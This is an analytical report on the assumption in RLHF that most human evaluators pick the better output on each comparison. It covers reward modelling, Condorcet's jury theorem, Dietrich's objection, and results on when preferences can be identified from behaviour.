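# Assuming only that a large group of human evaluators is more often right than wrong: what it means, how it defines a reward, and what it costs to learn from

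## Why must anything be assumed about human evaluators?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an output good, but people can still choose between two outputs. They use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant technique for aligning these models' behaviour with human goals and values.

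During this training, such a system learns what "better" means only from people's choices, and people misread things and fall for confident prose. The method therefore needs an assumption that connects their choices to what is actually better. One modest assumption is that, on every comparison of two options, a large group of people is more often right than wrong. This report calls it the per-comparison majority assumption.

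### From picks to a reward

The procedure has three steps, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear early example. The OpenAI team wanted a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. They first sent paid evaluators pairs of summaries of the same post and asked them to pick the better one. Here and below, an evaluator is anyone who makes such a pick, and a comparison is the question of which of two options is better.

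Next they fitted a reward model to the picks. A reward model takes a post and a single summary and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the summary people picked gets a higher number than the one they passed over. For each pick the penalty is

−log σ( r(picked) − r(passed over) )

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the picked summary already scores far ahead, the penalty is close to zero. If the model has the two the wrong way round, the penalty is large. (The logistic form comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which has faults of its own.)

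Finally, they trained the summarising model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score was the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. They used the reward model in place of human evaluators because people are slow. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, while the main training runs went through a million summaries.

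Evaluators preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. But when Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against the reward model, evaluators liked the summaries less and less, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries, because the reward model no longer predicted evaluators' picks. Our concern is an earlier failure, in which the picks themselves don't track quality. Improving the later steps can't fix that.

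### Two summaries of a bridge report

Suppose an engineering firm inspects a bridge and writes a forty-page report. Its main recommendation is to close the bridge to heavy lorries until a crew replaces two corroded bearings. An AI system produces two summaries of the report. The plain summary gives the recommendation correctly, in rather flat prose. The polished summary is better organised and more confidently worded, but it contains one subtle error. It says the bridge should be closed to heavy lorries only if the corrosion spreads. Of 100 evaluators, 60 pick the polished summary.

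The numbers are invented, but the mistake is a realistic one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs while another group gave the same outputs an overall score. Factual errors did lower the score, but far less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful marking of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive text. (The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers themselves, so their marks are a better estimate of the truth, and no more than that.)

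In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's written critiques to help them, so they had missed many without that help. Some of the summaries were deliberately written to mislead, so the researchers knew which flaw to look for. Assisted readers found the intended flaw in these summaries 50% more often.

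### What the picks cannot settle

The 60 picks have two possible explanations. Either the polished summary is better and each evaluator has a 60% chance of picking the better option, or the plain summary is better and each evaluator has a 40% chance of picking it. Both explanations predict 60 picks in 100 and 600 in 1,000, so collecting more votes makes the 60% estimate more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. We have to rule out the 40% chance on some other ground, and the per-comparison majority assumption does this.

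Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that outputs that behaviour whatever the reward is.

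Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify what the person wants. If we take the sensible account, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner seek low reward instead of high, the predicted behaviour is identical and the description is barely longer. Some silly accounts, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts by rote, are even simpler than the sensible one. These results are partly informal, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit, because an account's simplicity depends on the language used to write it. They still seem right to conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. They connect this with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

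The same ambiguity turns up in real data. In the OpenAI project, evaluators agreed with each other 72% of the time. A single evaluator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three evaluators did so 77% of the time. Try a crude model in which every comparison has a right answer and everyone, researchers included, finds it independently with the same probability a. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

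a² + (1 − a)² = 0.72

which gives a ≈ 0.83. The model then predicts that the majority of three will agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to what Stiennon and colleagues observed. But the equation has a second solution, a ≈ 0.17, and that one also predicts 78%. A group of competent judges and a group of perverse ones would leave the same agreement figures behind. Everyone discards the 0.17, and they should, but nothing in the figures tells them to.

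Developers can sometimes measure how accurate human evaluators are by planting errors and counting how many people find them. But developers want human judgement most where nobody already knows the right answer, and they need another assumption to conclude that evaluators are as accurate in those cases as they were on the planted errors.

Standard practice already assumes a great deal about human evaluators, so the question is how little we can assume. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), RLHF methods assume that a true reward function exists and that people's preferences reflect it, apart from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions in the usual practice: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining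 the answers recovers the true signal.

### Three standards of "right"

A group can be more often right than wrong only if there is a true ordering, meaning the ranking of the options that evaluators are trying to report. At least three standards could determine this ordering, and they lead to different rankings of the bridge summaries.

Under a factual standard, the facts determine which answer is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is the president of the United States. The bridge comparison is mostly like the question about the president, because the report either makes the closure conditional or it doesn't. If accuracy on the main recommendation decides the comparison, the 60 evaluators are wrong.

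A developer can also define the correct answer as the one they would choose. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgement, and hired evaluators because they lacked the time to do all the comparisons themselves. In this role, which Coyne calls "extension", evaluators extend the designers' views to new cases, and they are wrong whenever the designers would have picked otherwise, even if the designers have poor taste.

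Many comparisons also involve values, such as how much of a short summary should go to the cost of the repair and how much to the danger. For such cases, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) offers a reflective standard. Quick answers go wrong because of bias, missing expertise and limits on what anyone can think through in the time, among other reasons. The essay therefore defines the right answer as the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. In the bridge case, this standard probably agrees with the factual one, since most of the 60 would presumably switch once somebody showed them the sentence in the report.

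*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that it is unclear whether the reflective standard is well defined for actual people, who are not perfect reasoners with errors added on top. It also predicts that some disagreements between people and cultures will remain after any amount of reflection. In those cases, there is no single true ordering for the majority to be right about.

Under a preference standard, "better" means whatever the group prefers. The polished summary is better because 60 of 100 evaluators prefer it, even if their preference rests on an error. The majority is therefore right almost by definition, except when a sample misrepresents the population or evaluators select the wrong option by accident. The per-comparison majority assumption adds almost nothing under this standard. It has content only under the factual and reflective standards, where a majority can be wrong.

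Under the preference standard, we still have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. This voting problem is hard. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Each majority is "right" by this standard, but together they form a cycle. Three well-known voting rules produce three different rankings from the same votes.

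Some writers also doubt that present preferences are the right target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences people reveal by their choices may be misinformed or harmful, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that preferences adequately represent human values.

The choice of standard affects how evaluators' answers should be used. If evaluators give evidence about a fact, Coyne argues, reducing their answers to a majority verdict can be defensible. If they give evidence about what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is part of the result, and reporting only the majority verdict loses it. In Coyne's third case, evaluators have authority, something like a small legislature drawn from the public, so they shouldn't be expected to agree, and low agreement doesn't indicate poor work.

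### Disagreement as noise, disagreement as values

Forty evaluators disagreed with the other sixty. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two old ways to interpret such a split. On one view, some options are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of which. Condorcet developed this view in the 18th century, assuming that each voter ranks two candidates correctly with some probability above one half. On the other view, people want different things, and a vote finds a compromise among them.

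With only two options, the procedure is the same whether votes are estimates of the truth or expressions of what voters want. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) justifies majority rule both as the only rule with a certain set of desirable properties and as the best guess at the truth when voters are independent and equally reliable, each with a better than even chance of being right. The two views differ in how they interpret disagreement. If votes are estimates, one side is mistaken, whereas if they express wants, the minority has been outvoted without making a mistake.

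There is good evidence that human judgments are noisy. When the OpenAI researchers compared summaries among themselves, they agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on difficulty, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparison. Some of that increase may be politeness. Inconsistency within one person is stronger evidence of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time. The test was small, with 75 comparisons in all, but few people change their values much in three days.

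Disagreement between evaluators may equally reflect different values. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and neither is mistaken. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) objects that the usual fitting method treats all comparisons as noisy readings of one shared truth, when people can legitimately differ in their values and priorities. Agreement rates between people can't show whether disagreement comes from error or from values. The 83% in the crude model above could be each person's chance of being right, or the share of the population with the more common taste. Asking the same person the same question twice helps more, since a stable difference in taste should produce the same answer both times.

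Even that test has gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that evaluators sometimes have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Other evaluators consistently read the question differently, with some taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is worrying for the majority assumption because, unlike errors that fall evenly on both sides, errors that lean one way can reverse the majority's verdict.

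Which view fits depends on the comparison. When evaluators split between two accurate summaries, one brief and one full, they may only have different preferences. They split over the plain and polished summaries of the bridge report mostly because some noticed the error and others didn't. The per-comparison majority assumption fits the second kind of case, so from here on disagreement means noise around a shared true ordering, except where differing values are explicitly mentioned.

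## What does it mean that a large group is more often right than wrong on each comparison?

Take a population of possible evaluators and two options, a and b, where a stands higher in the true ordering. Put the comparison to everyone and count the share who pick a. The per-comparison majority assumption is that, for every such pair,

share of the population that picks a = 1/2 + γ(a, b), with γ(a, b) > 0

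The number γ is the edge on that comparison. If 53% of people pick the better option, the edge is 0.03. If the whole population splits over the bridge summaries the way the 100 evaluators did, 40% pick the accurate one and the edge is −0.10. That one comparison makes the assumption false for that population, because the assumption covers every pair.

The edge depends on the population and the conditions as well as on the pair. Structural engineers would presumably have a positive edge on the bridge summaries, and so might the general public if they were also shown the relevant page of the report. People also answer inconsistently, so a person who would pick the better option seven times out of ten counts as 0.7 of a correct answer. If two options are tied in the true ordering, there is no right answer and the assumption doesn't apply.

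The assumption allows any positive edge, even one in a million. With finitely many comparisons, the smallest edge is positive, but nobody knows its size in advance. If there are infinitely many, the edges can shrink towards zero without reaching it. A stronger assumption would set an edge floor, which is a minimum edge that holds on every comparison, such as 0.05.

### A random member, a majority, a meeting

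The phrase "a large group is more often right than wrong" has at least three readings. It can mean that a randomly chosen member is probably right, that most of the group is right, or that the group would probably reach the right verdict if its members discussed the question.

If everyone in the group answers the same comparison once, a randomly chosen member is more likely to be right than wrong exactly when the majority is right. For example, if 530 of 1,000 people pick the better option, the majority is right, and a randomly chosen member is right with probability 0.53.

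In a small group whose members answer partly at random, the majority can be more often right than wrong even when a randomly chosen member is not. Owen, Grofman and Feld, in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1989), give the example of five voters, three of whom are right 80% of the time and two of whom are always wrong. A random member is right 48% of the time. The majority is right exactly when all three better voters are, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. This mismatch disappears in large groups. Owen and colleagues prove that if members vote independently and their average accuracy stays above one half, the majority's chance of being right tends to one as the group grows, however unevenly skill is spread. If the average stays below one half, that chance tends to zero.

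The per-comparison majority assumption concerns people who judge separately. If they deliberate, their initial split doesn't determine the verdict. Discussion might lead the bridge evaluators to the right answer, but a confident speaker could also talk a group out of it. We could define an edge for deliberating groups using the share of all possible twelve-person groups whose discussion would end in the right verdict, but a positive edge among individuals wouldn't guarantee a positive edge among groups, or vice versa.

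### Condorcet's jury theorem

In practice, a developer polls a sample rather than the whole population and hopes that the sample's majority verdict matches the population's. The classic result here is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote, each is right with the same probability p > 1/2, and the votes are independent, meaning that learning whether some voters are right doesn't change the chance that the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches one.

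To see why it rises, add two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the group had split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. They rescue a wrong verdict with probability

C · pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ · p²

and spoil a right one with probability

C · pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ · (1 − p)²

where C is the number of ways to choose which m voters form the minority. Both expressions contain the factor C · pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹. What remains is p for the rescue and 1 − p for the spoiling, so the newcomers do more good than harm exactly when p is above one half.

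The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As n grows, the share of right votes converges to p. Since p is above one half, the probability that the share is one half or less goes to zero.

If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 58% of the time with 101 voters, 74% with 1,001 and 98% with 10,001. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) reports about 99.999999987% for 100,000 voters.

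When each voter's accuracy is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority of a larger group less likely to be right. At an accuracy of 0.49, a majority of 1,001 voters is right 26% of the time and a majority of 10,001 only 2%. This is why Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) write in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that the theorem "rests on a knife's edge". For the bridge summaries, where p is 0.4, the majority of 1,001 randomly chosen evaluators would pick the accurate summary less than once in a billion polls.

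A group that is reliably wrong is still informative, since anyone who knew it was wrong could reverse its verdicts. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that the best weighting of independent votes gives a negative weight to any voter whose accuracy is below one half, as an engineer might do with a miscalibrated sensor. They would like to believe that jurors and peer reviewers are never that reliably wrong. But to reverse a verdict, we have to know whether the group is more often wrong than right, and we can't tell that from the votes, for the same reason that 60 picks in 100 had two explanations.

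### Why average accuracy is not enough

A developer collects verdicts on many comparisons, and accuracy varies between them. Suppose that on six comparisons in ten, 70% of the population is right, and on the other four, 30% is. Average accuracy is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

so a random evaluator is right more often than not on a random comparison. A very large group gets the six right and the four wrong, and its majority verdicts are therefore right 60% of the time. More voters can't improve on this, because they only make the four wrong verdicts more certain.

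The group in that example still does better than its members, but Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which the group does worse. A government asks its economic advisers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recession is coming. Half the questions are easy, and each adviser gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each adviser gets them right with probability 0.49. A single adviser is therefore right 74% of the time. A large enough panel gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong, so its accuracy falls towards 50% as it grows. By the same arithmetic as before, its accuracy is about 63% with 1,001 advisers and 51% with 10,001.

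In a more extreme case, everyone is right on one comparison in twenty and 49% are right on the rest. Average accuracy is then nearly 52%, yet the majority of a large group is right only 5% of the time. If instead 51% are right on nine comparisons in ten and nobody is right on the tenth, average accuracy is 46%, but the majority is right 90% of the time. So a developer who knows that evaluators are right 54% of the time overall can infer almost nothing about how often the majority is right without also knowing how accuracy varies across comparisons. The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues reported are also averages, so they have the same limitation.

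The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates general competence, a voter's accuracy over a whole class of questions, from specific competence, the accuracy given the facts of a particular one. General competence is the average of specific competence, weighted by how often each set of facts occurs:

P(right) = Σ P(right | x) · P(x), summed over the possible facts x

If specific competence is above one half for every x, general competence must be too, but general competence can be above one half even when specific competence is below it for some x. Someone can be good at guilty-or-innocent questions in general and still be wrong more often than right when an honest-looking witness is lying. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, discusses a similar worry about AI training, starting from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make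 regular, predictable errors. Such errors can make people wrong more often than right on the comparisons where they occur, even if people do well on average.

### What independence requires

Whether evaluators' votes are independent depends on what we hold fixed. Evaluators hardly seem independent when they share a language, read the same news and are each too easily persuaded by confident prose.

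For any one comparison, a fixed share of the population is right. If we draw people at random and ask each of them separately, their answers are independent, even if many of them share a misconception. This is like drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds 40 white balls and 60 black ones. Each draw is white with probability 0.4, whatever colours came before, even if all 60 black balls were painted from the same pot. A shared misconception does lower the share of people who are right, which makes the edge on that comparison smaller or negative.

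Random drawing also meets Condorcet's requirement that all voters be equally accurate. Evaluators differ a great deal in accuracy, but before we know whom we have drawn, every draw has the same probability of being right, equal to the share of the population that is right. If a group instead grows by adding weaker members to stronger ones, its majority can become less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes drawing members anonymously from the population as one way to avoid this.

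In a real poll nobody is asked twice, so the draws are not quite independent. Each correct evaluator drawn leaves fewer correct ones to draw, which makes the votes very slightly negatively correlated. This should not lower the majority's accuracy. Kaniovski (2008) proves, for one model of juries with equally accurate members, that negative correlation raises the majority's accuracy and positive correlation lowers it.

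The argument fails if the draws aren't random or the evaluators aren't independent. A developer who recruits everyone through one contractor gets, at best, a random sample of that contractor's workforce, which may be right more or less often than the population the developer had in mind. Evaluators aren't independent if they see each other's answers, or if only some batches of them receive a garbled instruction.

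### Dietrich's objection

The urn argument establishes independence for one fixed comparison, but the argument that people are competent usually rests on their record across many comparisons. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this mismatch undermines the usual defence of the theorem.

Dietrich objects that one version of that defence argues for competence by picking a case at random from a large class, but argues for independence by holding one case fixed. "One cannot have it both ways", he writes. In his example, several judges must decide whether to convict a defendant. The argument for competence is that misleading evidence can fool the judges in a particular case, but such cases are exceptions, so a judge is right more often than not over the whole run of cases. The argument for independence is that, although the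 judges hear the same witnesses, nothing is left to connect one judge's error with another's once we fix the case and all its evidence.

If we hold fixed the case and every common cause of the votes, it is reasonable to assume that the votes are independent. Common causes include the shared evidence, the judges' deliberation, and even the temperature of the room. But we can't know that the judges are competent on this case. An observer might see that the evidence points strongly towards guilt and expect nearly every judge to convict. The judges' accuracy is then close to one if the defendant is guilty and close to zero if not, so the observer can't tell which it is without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

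Suppose instead that the case varies. Competence now looks plausible, since most cases aren't misleading. Dietrich adds that a person who noticed he was usually wrong could start reversing his judgements. (To notice this, he would need to learn the right answers, and people who evaluate AI outputs often never do.) But the votes aren't independent. If we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters got a case wrong, the most likely explanation is misleading evidence, so the next voter is probably wrong too. If the votes were independent, those 99 errors wouldn't change the probability that the next voter is wrong.

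The per-comparison majority assumption belongs with the fixed case. Polling evaluators randomly and separately makes their answers independent, but we have to assume competence on every comparison, including the misleading ones, and Dietrich argues that nobody can know this. His objection leaves the assumption consistent, but it means that evidence of good average performance can't support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that once we fix all the common causes, some of the possible circumstances will "almost inevitably" be misleading, and voters in them will be wrong more often than right. It adds that theorems implying that huge groups are infallible might even count as "arguments against their own premises". This objection applies fully here, because the per-comparison majority assumption implies that a large enough sample gets every comparison right. Yet sometimes all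 the available evidence points the wrong way. If every published trial happened to favour the worse of two answers to a medical question, no number of evaluators would correct the error.

This seems to me to refute the assumption if it is taken literally, as a claim about all possible comparisons. It may still be true of a narrower set, such as those where evaluators have the relevant evidence and the time to read it.

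### Weaker premises and correlated votes

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the objection and look for premises that can be true together. They keep the assumption of independence for a fixed problem and weaken the assumption of competence. Voters no longer need to be competent on every problem, but across problems an accuracy of 0.51 must be at least as common as 0.49, 0.6 at least as common as 0.4, and so on for every pair that sums to 1. They also assume that all voters are equally accurate on any given problem, which random polling provides.

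Under these premises larger groups still do better, or at least no worse, but they don't become infallible. In the language of edges, the majority's accuracy tends to

(share of comparisons with γ > 0) + ½ · (share with γ = 0)

This explains why a larger group did better in one of the earlier examples and worse in the other. When 70% of evaluators are right on six comparisons in ten and 30% are right on the rest, an accuracy of 0.7 is more common than 0.3. The premise holds, and accuracy rises from 54% for one person to 60% for a very large group. For the economic advisers, an accuracy of 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never does, so the premise fails and the larger panel does worse.

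The weaker premise is much easier to believe, but neither it nor the votes identify the comparisons on which the majority is wrong.

Krishna Ladha had reached a similar result in 1993 by a different route, which both Dietrich and his later paper with Spiekermann discuss. Ladha considers an observer who can't tell the voters apart, and so finds it just as likely that only voters 1 and 3 are right as that only voters 2 and 5 are. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the votes behave as if a number α between 0 and 1 were first drawn at random, and each voter were then right with probability α, independently of the others. With some further conditions on α, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, but except in extreme cases its accuracy doesn't approach certainty as the group grows.

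Dietrich and Spiekermann show that α equals the share of correct votes in the long run, so on any given comparison it is 1/2 + γ. The per-comparison majority assumption is the special case in which α always exceeds one half.

According to some theorems, a large group can be nearly certain to reach the right answer even when votes are correlated. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes vary together, becomes small as the population grows. That condition can hold when each person's errors are tied only to those of a small circle of friends or colleagues, since most pairs of voters in a large population are then unconnected. It fails when the whole population is prone to the same mistake. In the 70–30 example, the correlation between any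 two voters' being right, taken over all ten comparisons, is only about 0.15, but it doesn't shrink as voters are added, and the majority's accuracy never exceeds 60%.

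## Why is this among the weakest assumptions one could make?

One assumption is weaker than another if it holds wherever the other holds and also in some other cases. The per-comparison majority assumption is weaker in this sense than most, but not all, of the alternatives.

Suppose that two thirds of a population pick summary A over summary B, and two thirds pick B over C. The rival assumptions differ in what they allow for A against C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks option a over option b is

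σ( β · (r(a) − r(b)) )

where r gives each option a score and β sets how closely choices follow the scores. In this model the odds multiply. Two to one and two to one make four to one, so exactly 80% must pick A over C. If accuracy merely rises with the gap in quality, the share must be more than two thirds, since the gap between A and C contains both smaller gaps. An edge floor of 0.05 requires at least 55%. The per-comparison majority assumption requires only more than 50%. If evaluators are right only on average, any share is possible. (Infallible evaluators would never have split two to one.)

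| Assumption | What it requires | What the whole population's votes then show |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible evaluators | Everyone picks the better option every time | The ordering, from a single person's answers |
| Bradley–Terry choice with known noise | Picks follow the formula above, and β is known | The ordering and the size of every gap |
| Accuracy rises with the gap in quality | More than half are right, and more still when the gap is wider | The ordering, and which gaps are wider |
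| Edge floor | At least a stated share above one half, such as 55%, are right on every comparison | The ordering, and how many votes are enough to find it |
| Positive edge on every comparison | More than half are right on every comparison | The ordering |
| Accuracy only on average | The share who are right, averaged over comparisons, is above one half | Which of two opposite orderings is wrong, but seldom which of two options is better |
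| No assumption | Nothing | Nothing about which option is better |

The first five assumptions all imply a positive edge on every comparison. Bradley–Terry implies this because σ is above one half whenever the better option has the higher score. A developer who fits a reward model in the usual way and treats its scores as estimates of true quality has therefore made the per-comparison majority assumption and assumed a good deal more. For instance, the formula turns a 60–40 split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 when β is 1. For the bridge summaries, that gap would favour the summary with the error.

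Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that reward models don't need the Bradley–Terry formula, because they only have to put outputs in the right order. Changing the rewards without changing that order leaves the best output the same. They assume instead that accuracy rises with the gap in quality, because people find close options harder to tell apart. This is plausible when the gap is easy to see. The two bridge summaries differ greatly in quality, since one would keep lorries on an unsafe bridge, but the difference was hard to notice and most evaluators chose wrongly.

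### Pairs that have no order of strength

Some of these assumptions are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. A population that is right 90% of the time on close pairs and 60% on distant ones can satisfy an edge floor, but it breaks the rule that accuracy rises with the gap. That rule lets edges shrink towards zero as options get closer, which a floor forbids. A floor and Bradley–Terry are also neither stronger nor weaker than each other, unless we know the smallest gap between scores. Infallible evaluators don't fit Bradley–Terry, because its formula never reaches 100% with finite scores.

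High average accuracy and a positive edge on every comparison also don't imply each other. A population that is right 90% of the time on average may be badly wrong on a few comparisons, and one with a positive edge on every comparison may average only 50.1%. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that an accuracy of 0.51 is at least as common as 0.49, and likewise for every pair of accuracies equally far above and below one half. This assumption is weaker than a positive edge on every comparison, and it implies an average of at least one half.

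"Weak" can also describe an evaluator who sometimes declines to answer. In *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, Kazemi, Chen and colleagues (2018) study searches in which a person says which of two objects is more similar to a target, such as a favourite film. The person may abstain when the two are about equally similar, but is assumed never to give a wrong answer. On close comparisons, this is a weaker requirement than the per-comparison majority assumption, which still requires a majority for the better option. On other comparisons it is much stronger, because the majority assumption allows 49% of answers to be wrong. They prefer abstention to the usual method of repeating the question and taking the majority answer, because repetition is expensive, some questions are hard even for experts, and a system often has only one person to ask.

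### What remains if the majority may be wrong

If the majority may be wrong on some comparisons and we don't know which, any set of votes, however large, has two explanations, as the 60 picks for the polished summary did. If a reward r gives the true ordering and the edge on some comparison is γ, then for the same votes the edge is −γ under the reversed reward −r. So if we allow any set of mistakes, no number of votes can distinguish a reward from its reverse.

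The same argument works for every other ordering. Say that 60% pick A over B, 60% pick B over C, and 60% pick A over C. Three options have six possible orderings, and each of them fits these votes if we count the majority as wrong wherever it disagrees. The per-comparison majority assumption leaves only A, B, C. Average accuracy above one half leaves three:

- A, B, C, with an average accuracy of 60%
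- B, A, C, with an average accuracy of 53%
- A, C, B, with an average accuracy of 53%

All three put A above C, but they differ on which summary is best. Reversing an ordering reverses the sign of its average edge, so average accuracy rules out one ordering from each opposite pair (exact ties aside). With ten options, 1,814,400 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings would remain. Limiting the errors to a small fraction of questions would leave fewer, but orderings that differ on a few pairs could still fit.

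The per-comparison majority assumption makes one prediction that a developer can check without knowing any right answers, which is that the whole population's majority preferences never form a cycle. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one majority would be wrong, because a true ordering can't go in a circle. The absence of cycles is only weak evidence for the assumption, though, because evaluators who ranked summaries by polish alone would produce none, and neither would evaluators who were wrong every time.

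### Preferences, errors and simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this symmetry to all behaviour by proving that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, but their argument depends on measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

Running the planner on the reward gives back the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three explanations by adding a few lines to that description:

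- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest reward on offer.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the lowest reward on offer.

All three are close to the minimum length. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a forum post, describes them as the claims that we have no preferences, that we are always fully rational, and that we are always fully anti-rational. A sensible explanation has to specify much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones.

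One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could "explain" the universe with an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that will ever happen, yet nobody takes this as a reason to distrust simplicity in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, responds by comparing general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could separate the two, but a physicist could use either one with the same practical results. But the choice between a reward and its reverse matters a great deal, because a system trained on one will do the opposite of a system trained on the other. This seems a good answer for anyone who wants to act on the reward rather than predict behaviour.

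A more technical reply to the conjecture is that a sensible explanation may be very long and still be the shortest one available, since people's wants and biases presumably do produce their behaviour. A strict preference for simplicity would then favour it over the reversed explanation, which needs a few more symbols for two minus signs. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, which is an unproven comparison between the sensible explanation and the silly ones. But it's a weak defence against reversal, because which of the two explanations needs the extra symbols depends on the programming language, and a small change of notation could make the wrong one shorter.

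*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges that we usually know what other people want in ordinary life. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that people share about one another and didn't learn from observation alone. It is unclear how many such assumptions a machine would need. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* offers the guess that a few would be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

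Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried adding a few assumptions. They simulated people moving around a grid of rewards and penalties with various biases, such as giving in to nearby temptations or misjudging the risk of slipping. A neural network then had to learn both the rewards and how each person planned. Assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks wasn't enough, because seeking r and avoiding −r still looked identical. To tell them apart, the researchers either assumed that people plan nearly optimally or gave the network the true rewards for some of the tasks. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than this gained.

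Both remedies have counterparts for human evaluators. Telling the network some of the rewards is like testing evaluators on planted errors, where the developer knows the right answer. Assuming near-optimal planning is like assuming a positive edge, but it demands more, because the edge can be tiny. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a positive edge is a normative assumption, and it directly excludes the reversed reward.

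The assumption doesn't rule out the explanation that people want nothing. If every option has a reward of zero, they all tie, and the assumption doesn't apply to ties. Strictly, then, a majority verdict shows only that the preferred option isn't worse. To conclude that it is better, we must also assume that the two options differ in quality.

### Small in size, large in scope

The per-comparison majority assumption is weak on any one comparison, where 50.1% accuracy is enough, but it is a strong requirement overall because it must hold on every comparison. It is equivalent to average accuracy above one half on every possible mix of comparisons, including a mix that contains only one.

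A hundred summaries make 4,950 pairs. If the majority had a 99.9% chance of being right on each pair, independently of the rest, it would be right on all of them less than 1% of the time. Real errors share causes, so they would probably cluster, and the chance of being right on every pair could be much higher. Still, someone could reasonably believe that evaluators are right 90% of the time on average and doubt that the majority is right every time. Which assumption is stronger depends on whether we compare how accurate evaluators must be or how many pairs the assumption must hold for.

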